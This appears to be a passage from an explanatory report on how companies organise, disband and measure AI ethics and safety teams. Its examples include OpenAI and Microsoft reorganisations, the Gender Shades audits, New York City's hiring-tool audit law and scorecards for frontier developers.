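Suppose the clinic software company disbands its two-person review team and announces that fairness is now every engineer's responsibility. Both reviewers move to product teams. A reader who wants to know whether the company still checks features like double-booking can start with the mandate, the written duty to do this work. If no job description includes it, the work will probably stop when people get busy. OpenAI gave the economic research from AGI Readiness to a named executive, so outsiders know whom to ask about it. They have no such person to ask about the staff who, in Brundage's words, were being "distributed among other teams" (Fortune, 2024).

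A reorganisation may have moved the authority to make decisions. If a reviewer used to have to approve each feature before launch and the product manager now does so instead, the company has removed a check, even if nobody lost a job. The loss is smaller if the reviewers could only give advice.

A team needs resources as well as a mandate. Superalignment had an ambitious mandate but too few processors. Most teams are short of staff time, which a company can overstate by counting everyone who is partly involved. If ten engineers who each spend 5% of their time on fairness replace two people who worked on it full time, the headcount rises but the staff time falls by three quarters. After the closure, Microsoft said it had increased the number of people accountable for its AI principles over six years. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know how much of their time those people spent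 on this work.

Whom the new owners report to also matters. In July 2026 OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). If Jain reports to that vice-president, someone also responsible for research will settle many of her disagreements with the researchers before Altman or the board hears about them. The merger could also get safety problems fixed sooner, because the same executive can order the researchers to fix them.

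Publications are the easiest of these things to check from outside, but they can mislead for a while. Syme reported in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers* that the researchers hurried to publish their studies before Musk took over, so their output would have looked healthiest just before the team disappeared. Papers can also appear months after their authors have moved to other work. A regular report with new figures, such as Microsoft's annual account of how many products its reviewers examined, is a better sign.

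Any judgement about a reorganised team needs to be checked again after six months or a year. In October 2022 Montgomery could plausibly describe the change at Microsoft as a redistribution, but by March 2023 the team no longer existed.

### Spreading the work or keeping one team

Meta in 2023 and OpenAI in 2026 both said they were bringing safety work closer to the people who build the products. There is a good case for this, because the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often heard about a product too late to change it easily. Microsoft's experience with the image generator also suggests that a separate team may achieve little if it can only write memos.

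Montgomery's remarks contain the best argument against spreading ethics work across product teams. He told the Ethics and Society team that Microsoft was under intense pressure to ship OpenAI's models, and that more of the team's work would therefore move to the product teams. This meant that the people responsible for raising objections would be the same people Microsoft was pressing to ship faster. An engineer in that position may sincerely care about ethics and still put off a test until after the launch.

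A dedicated team can also choose its own questions. Twitter's researchers examined a cropping tool that was already in use, which a team working on the next version might have had no reason to do. Outsiders can hold a named team to account, too. Journalists noticed when Microsoft closed Ethics and Society, but they would hardly have noticed if forty engineers had each stopped spending an hour a week on the same work.

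The evidence for either arrangement is thin, consisting of interviews and a handful of cases rather than a comparison of similar companies that organised the work differently. It probably also makes central teams look better, because their former members can tell reporters about the racial filter they advised against, while reporters are unlikely to hear about a specialist inside a product team who quietly got a bad feature changed.

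A company can resolve much of the disagreement by separating the tasks. Engineers and the specialists who work alongside them can do most of the testing and nearly all of the repairs. One office outside the product groups should keep the full list of risks, control its own budget and be able to take disagreements to the board. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI comes fairly close to this. OpenAI's new arrangement could work the same way if Jain's office has the staff and authority to combine the subject leads' findings. If a company closes a central team without leaving such an office in place, there is little reason to trust its promise of better integration.

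### Teams that lasted

A list of closures makes them look more common than they are, because journalists report that a company has closed its ethics team but have no reason to report that it still has one, since few people would read that story. For example, a March 2023 article covered companies that were cutting their AI ethics teams in the race to release products (Bove, 2023).

News coverage can make closures look much more common than they are. Suppose 50 companies have an ethics team and ten of them close it within four years. The press reports all ten closures but mentions only five of the surviving teams. A reader who relies on the news would know of 15 teams and conclude that two thirds of ethics teams had closed, when the true figure is one in five. These numbers are invented, because nobody has a complete list of such teams. The seven confirmed closures are also concentrated in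 a few famous companies, with three of them at OpenAI.

Several bodies have lasted. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI outlived Ethics and Society and was still running the Sensitive Uses review in 2026. Platformer counted three groups still working on responsible AI at Microsoft after Ethics and Society closed in 2023. OpenAI described its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, and the group was still there in October 2026, when the dismissed researchers addressed their letter to it. When OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division in 2023, it created three teams, Superalignment, Preparedness and Safety Systems, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems got much less attention than the other two, but it had its own head until the merger with research in July 2026.

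The bodies that lasted mostly run a routine that the company needs before it can release a product, which may help explain why they survived. Superalignment and AGI Readiness worked on questions about the future, which a company can postpone without delaying a launch. But this explanation is a guess from a few cases, and survival doesn't show that a body is any good, since a team that never objects to anything may be the least likely to be disbanded.

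News coverage also misses some losses. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), and a team can lose most of its members this way without any announcement. Small companies can close a team without journalists hearing of it. To estimate how often teams close, a researcher would have to list the teams that existed on a given date, including the obscure ones, and find out what had happened to each a few years later.

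## Measuring whether a watchdog or team changes anything

A team can survive for years without changing a product, so results are a better test than survival. But results are hard to measure because a checker's successes are mostly harms that never happen. If the clinic software company drops double-booking on its reviewer's advice, patients won't know that they would otherwise have waited an hour. Companies also rarely credit their critics. OpenAI shelved its adult mode for reasons close to those its advisers had given, but outsiders don't know how much the advice mattered.

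Many watchdogs and ethics teams therefore report what they did, such as how many cases they reviewed or reports they published. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026) describes a similar habit among governments. The institute, a British research organisation, complained that officials check whether organisations have published principles or completed risk assessments, but pay less attention to whether anyone is better off. It found "little evidence about whether governance interventions are achieving their intended aims".

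### A ladder of evidence

Evidence that a watchdog or ethics team has an effect can be ranked from weakest to strongest, and the stronger kinds are harder to get.

| Rung | Example from the clinic software company | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The reviewer examined 40 features this year | Managers may have ignored all 40 reviews |
| Response | The product manager promised to limit double bookings | The person who made the promise may change jobs |
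| Changed practice | The software now limits them | The company may have planned this anyway |
| Less harm | Fewer patients from poor postcodes wait over an hour | Something else may have shortened the waits |

The upper two rungs need a comparison. Suppose the share of patients who wait over an hour falls from 20% to 12% after the company limits double bookings, but also falls from 20% to 14% at clinics that never used the feature, perhaps because the flu season ended. The limit then probably accounts for only two of the eight percentage points. Economists call this calculation a *difference in differences*. It assumes that both groups of clinics would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is easier to believe if somebody assigned the clinics at random. The Gujarat experiment reached the top rung because it assigned factories at random and then measured their pollution.

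### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known attempt to measure an AI audit's effect involves products that are now mostly of historical interest. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products in May 2017 that labelled faces as male or female: IBM's, Microsoft's and Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Existing test sets were mostly made up of light-skinned people (about 80% in one of them), so they built a more balanced set from photographs of members of parliaments. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

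They sent the results to the three companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the groups it got wrong most and least often.

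| Product | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 19.3 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 30.1 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 | Unknown |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 | Unknown |

The average gap for the named companies fell from 29.6 points to 7.3, an improvement of 22.4 points before rounding. For the other two, Amazon and Kairos, it was 26.9 points in August 2018. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so the difference in improvement can't be calculated directly. If they also started at 29.6 points, which is a guess, they improved by only 2.7 points, 19.7 less than the named companies.

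The named companies very likely improved more than Amazon and Kairos. To match the named companies' average improvement, Amazon's gap would have had to start at about 54 points and Kairos's at about 45. A 54-point gap would mean that Amazon's product was wrong more than half the time on at least one group, which is worse than guessing at random.

That doesn't prove that naming the companies was the reason. Buolamwini and Gebru had chosen large suppliers. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police used its software, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit. Kairos had therefore read the criticism too, even though the audit hadn't named it. The named companies may also have already been working on improvements.

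The companies' responses, together with the retest, are strong evidence that the audit at least sped up the changes at IBM and Microsoft. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft did so after 189 days. Both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and companies rarely credit a critic in this way. The evidence is weaker for Megvii, which said little about the audit in English.

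The retest also shows why a company's response should count for less than a change in its practice. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99% confidence, while the audit counted every face the software detected. Both figures may be accurate, but a watchdog that accepted IBM's would have thought the problem nearly solved.

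Neither audit reached the top rung, because they measured errors in labelling faces by sex, not how often those errors hurt anybody or whether software that identifies people had also improved. Fixing the errors also created a new problem when IBM, seeking more varied training data, collected photographs from Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. A more accurate product can also be more useful for surveillance, which some of the people it had mislabelled might not want.

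In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until Congress regulated it. The protests were probably the main cause, but campaigners already had the audit to cite, as Amazon shareholders had done in a letter asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police. An audit can have a second effect years later that a retest would not detect.

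### What auditors and their critics report

Most auditors have no such success to describe. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) is the survey Ali and colleagues cited, in which 80% of auditors had made recommendations that nobody implemented. It received 152 responses, mostly from the United States, but only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit.

A single ignored recommendation was enough to put an auditor among the 80%, so a better measure is how many lacked any promise that the company would act. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 (65%) lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53%) could not require changes before a product went into use. Only four of the 43 linked to an audit's results. Confidentiality agreements often prevented the others from doing so, and outsiders could seldom check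 what had happened after an audit.

In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and government bodies, to find out which audits lead to change. They judged journalism the most effective. One investigation led to the end of an algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. Campaigners also had clear successes, often in court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an order that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut welfare payments to people with developmental disabilities.

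The effect of academic audits was often unclear. Many ended with a published paper, and the word "accountability" appeared in only 14% of the abstracts of studies that tested a product, model or algorithm. Birhane and colleagues found that choosing a specific target and demanding a specific remedy mattered more than the details of the method. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 89% of respondents agreed that companies act on ethical problems in AI only under public pressure, which would help explain why journalists do well.

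The ranking is less certain than the individual cases. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues examined ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets, whose successes are famous. They did not calculate what share of the outlets' investigations changed anything. They also counted media coverage as a kind of impact, which favours journalists. Newspapers can also choose scandals that are already close to breaking, while academics may study problems that take years to fix. A watchdog can safely follow the advice to name a company and ask for something specific, but the findings don't show that a reporter would always achieve more than a researcher.

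### New York City's law on hiring tools

If companies ignore voluntary audits, mandatory ones might work better. New York City tried this with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must pay an independent auditor to check the tools every year for bias by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

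The audit's main result is an *impact ratio*. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but not as proof. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not forbid a low one.

Five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to applicants from 13 (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). By September 2024 around 25 companies had filed audits and the city had not taken action against anyone, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit. By November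 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if a tool's output outweighs every other criterion, overrules other conclusions or is the sole basis for a decision. Two companies could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them. Wright and colleagues call the result *null compliance*, meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

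The published audits mostly look reassuring. In the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. But an employer with a bad result had an incentive to decide that the law didn't apply to it, or to risk a fine and keep the result private. Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose another 50 people applied for the job in the example above without giving their sex, and the tool selected ten of them. If all 50 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 50 out of 150, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 once they accounted for applicants with missing data.

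In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but when the staff rang the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. The lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. The agency agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations, but this does not yet show that its practice has changed.

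The law may have changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service reported that some had stopped using the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law. That would protect applicants if the tools were more biased than the recruiters who replaced them, but employers don't have to audit their recruiters. Researchers still cannot say whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, and Wright and colleagues could not rule out an increase.

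A better law would require every large employer, even those that believe they are exempt, to file a statement in one public register. A missing statement would then be a clear breach. The same idea would help with Illinois's audits of frontier developers, which begin in 2028.

### Testing a charge of ethics washing

An effective ethics team's work may be invisible, so a lack of visible effect isn't enough to show that a company is ethics washing, though people often make the accusation on that basis. To test the charge fairly, evaluators need to decide in advance what evidence would count for and against it.

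| What to examine | Supports the charge | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that would cost money or delay a launch | Managers reject nearly all of it | Managers accept a fair share of it |
| Timing of changes | They follow bad press or a complaint | They come before outsiders know of the problem |
| Publicity | The company advertises the review but hides the findings | It publishes findings, including advice it rejected |
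| Products | They have the same faults as those of rivals without a team | They have fewer of the faults the team looks for |

The first row is probably the most informative. Suppose the clinic software company accepts 17 of its reviewer's 20 recommendations. That 85% acceptance rate would overstate the reviewer's influence if the 17 were changes to wording and default settings, while the other three would each have lost the company a customer. A team that wants to prove its worth should record the expected cost of each recommendation before managers reply, and check six months later whether the managers did what they promised.

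HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, comes fairly close to failing this test. It hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit some of its tools and set the scope itself. Critics said HireVue then misrepresented the results, and it made people accept a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue announced changes only after the campaign group EPIC had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law. But it did stop using facial analysis, a feature it had been selling.

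A single verdict on whether Axon listens to its ethics board would hide how the company's behavior changed. Axon accepted the board's advice on face recognition in 2019, but in 2022 it announced armed drones for schools without consulting the board.

Microsoft's public record does not settle the question. The company describes particular safeguards that its reviewers required, which counts against the charge, but it doesn't publish how many products the reviewers delayed or rejected. Much as with null compliance, an outsider who sees no rejected products can't tell whether the reviewers are weak or the company keeps rejections private. Microsoft could largely resolve the doubt by publishing how many launches it delayed each year on its reviewers' advice.

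The table leaves out motive, which outsiders can seldom prove. Ali and colleagues point out that organisations can play down measures of achievement, so that nobody learns whether a policy works. For someone deciding whether to trust the company's review, it matters more that the figures are missing than why.

### Scorecards and evaluations of frontier developers

Most of the evidence on frontier developers concerns particular faults, such as those they fixed after government institutes tested their models. Such fixes reach the third rung. Brundage and colleagues note that developers have also said outside review improved their internal tests. Neither shows whether developers build safer models because they expect outsiders to test them, which would be a much larger effect.

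Scorecards are meant to have that larger effect. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) describes earlier scorecards intended to improve companies' conduct or public policy, and scores developers on promises they had made to the US government. Because it scored the companies only once, it could measure how well they had kept their promises but not whether the scores changed anything. A repeated scorecard such as the AI Safety Index can show whether grades rise, but not whether the scorecard or something else, such as a new law, caused the rise.

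Researchers also have to notice changes that companies don't announce. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies such changes in frontier developers' safety frameworks. Gerchick and colleagues had a similar problem in New York, where employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. A watchdog that wants to measure its effect should save dated copies from the start, because it can't collect them later. The missing 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos are an example of the data lost by starting late.

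A scorecard's publisher could test its effect with fairly little extra work. It could choose 40 practices, collect evidence on all of them, and publish grades for a random 20. A year later it would check all 40 again. If developers had improved on eight of the practices with published grades and three of the others, that would suggest the grades had some effect, although a difference that size could be chance. The publisher would have to keep the other 20 grades private for a year, which would be hard to defend if one of them revealed an urgent danger, so it should leave any such practice out of the experiment and publish the evidence immediately.

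A large company could run a similar test of its internal reviewers, who rarely have time to examine every product. It would review all the high-risk products and choose at random which moderate-risk ones to review. Suppose it reviews 400 of the moderate-risk products and leaves another 400 to the ordinary process. Within a year, 20 of the reviewed products and 40 of the others cause a serious complaint. The difference is five percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.6, so the reviews probably helped. With only 100 products in each group, the margin would be about 7 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. The company would also need to look equally hard for complaints in both groups, since reviewers who follow up their own products will find more of the remaining faults.

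The clinic software company has too few products for a lottery, but it has plenty of clinics. It could give half of them, chosen at random, the reviewer's version of the feature, which sends a reminder and offers another time. The other half would keep their current booking system, without double-booking. After three months the company could compare the two groups' missed appointments and waiting times, in both rich and poor postcodes. If the reviewer's version cut missed appointments without making anyone wait longer, the reviewer could show the product manager that result the next time she objected to a launch.
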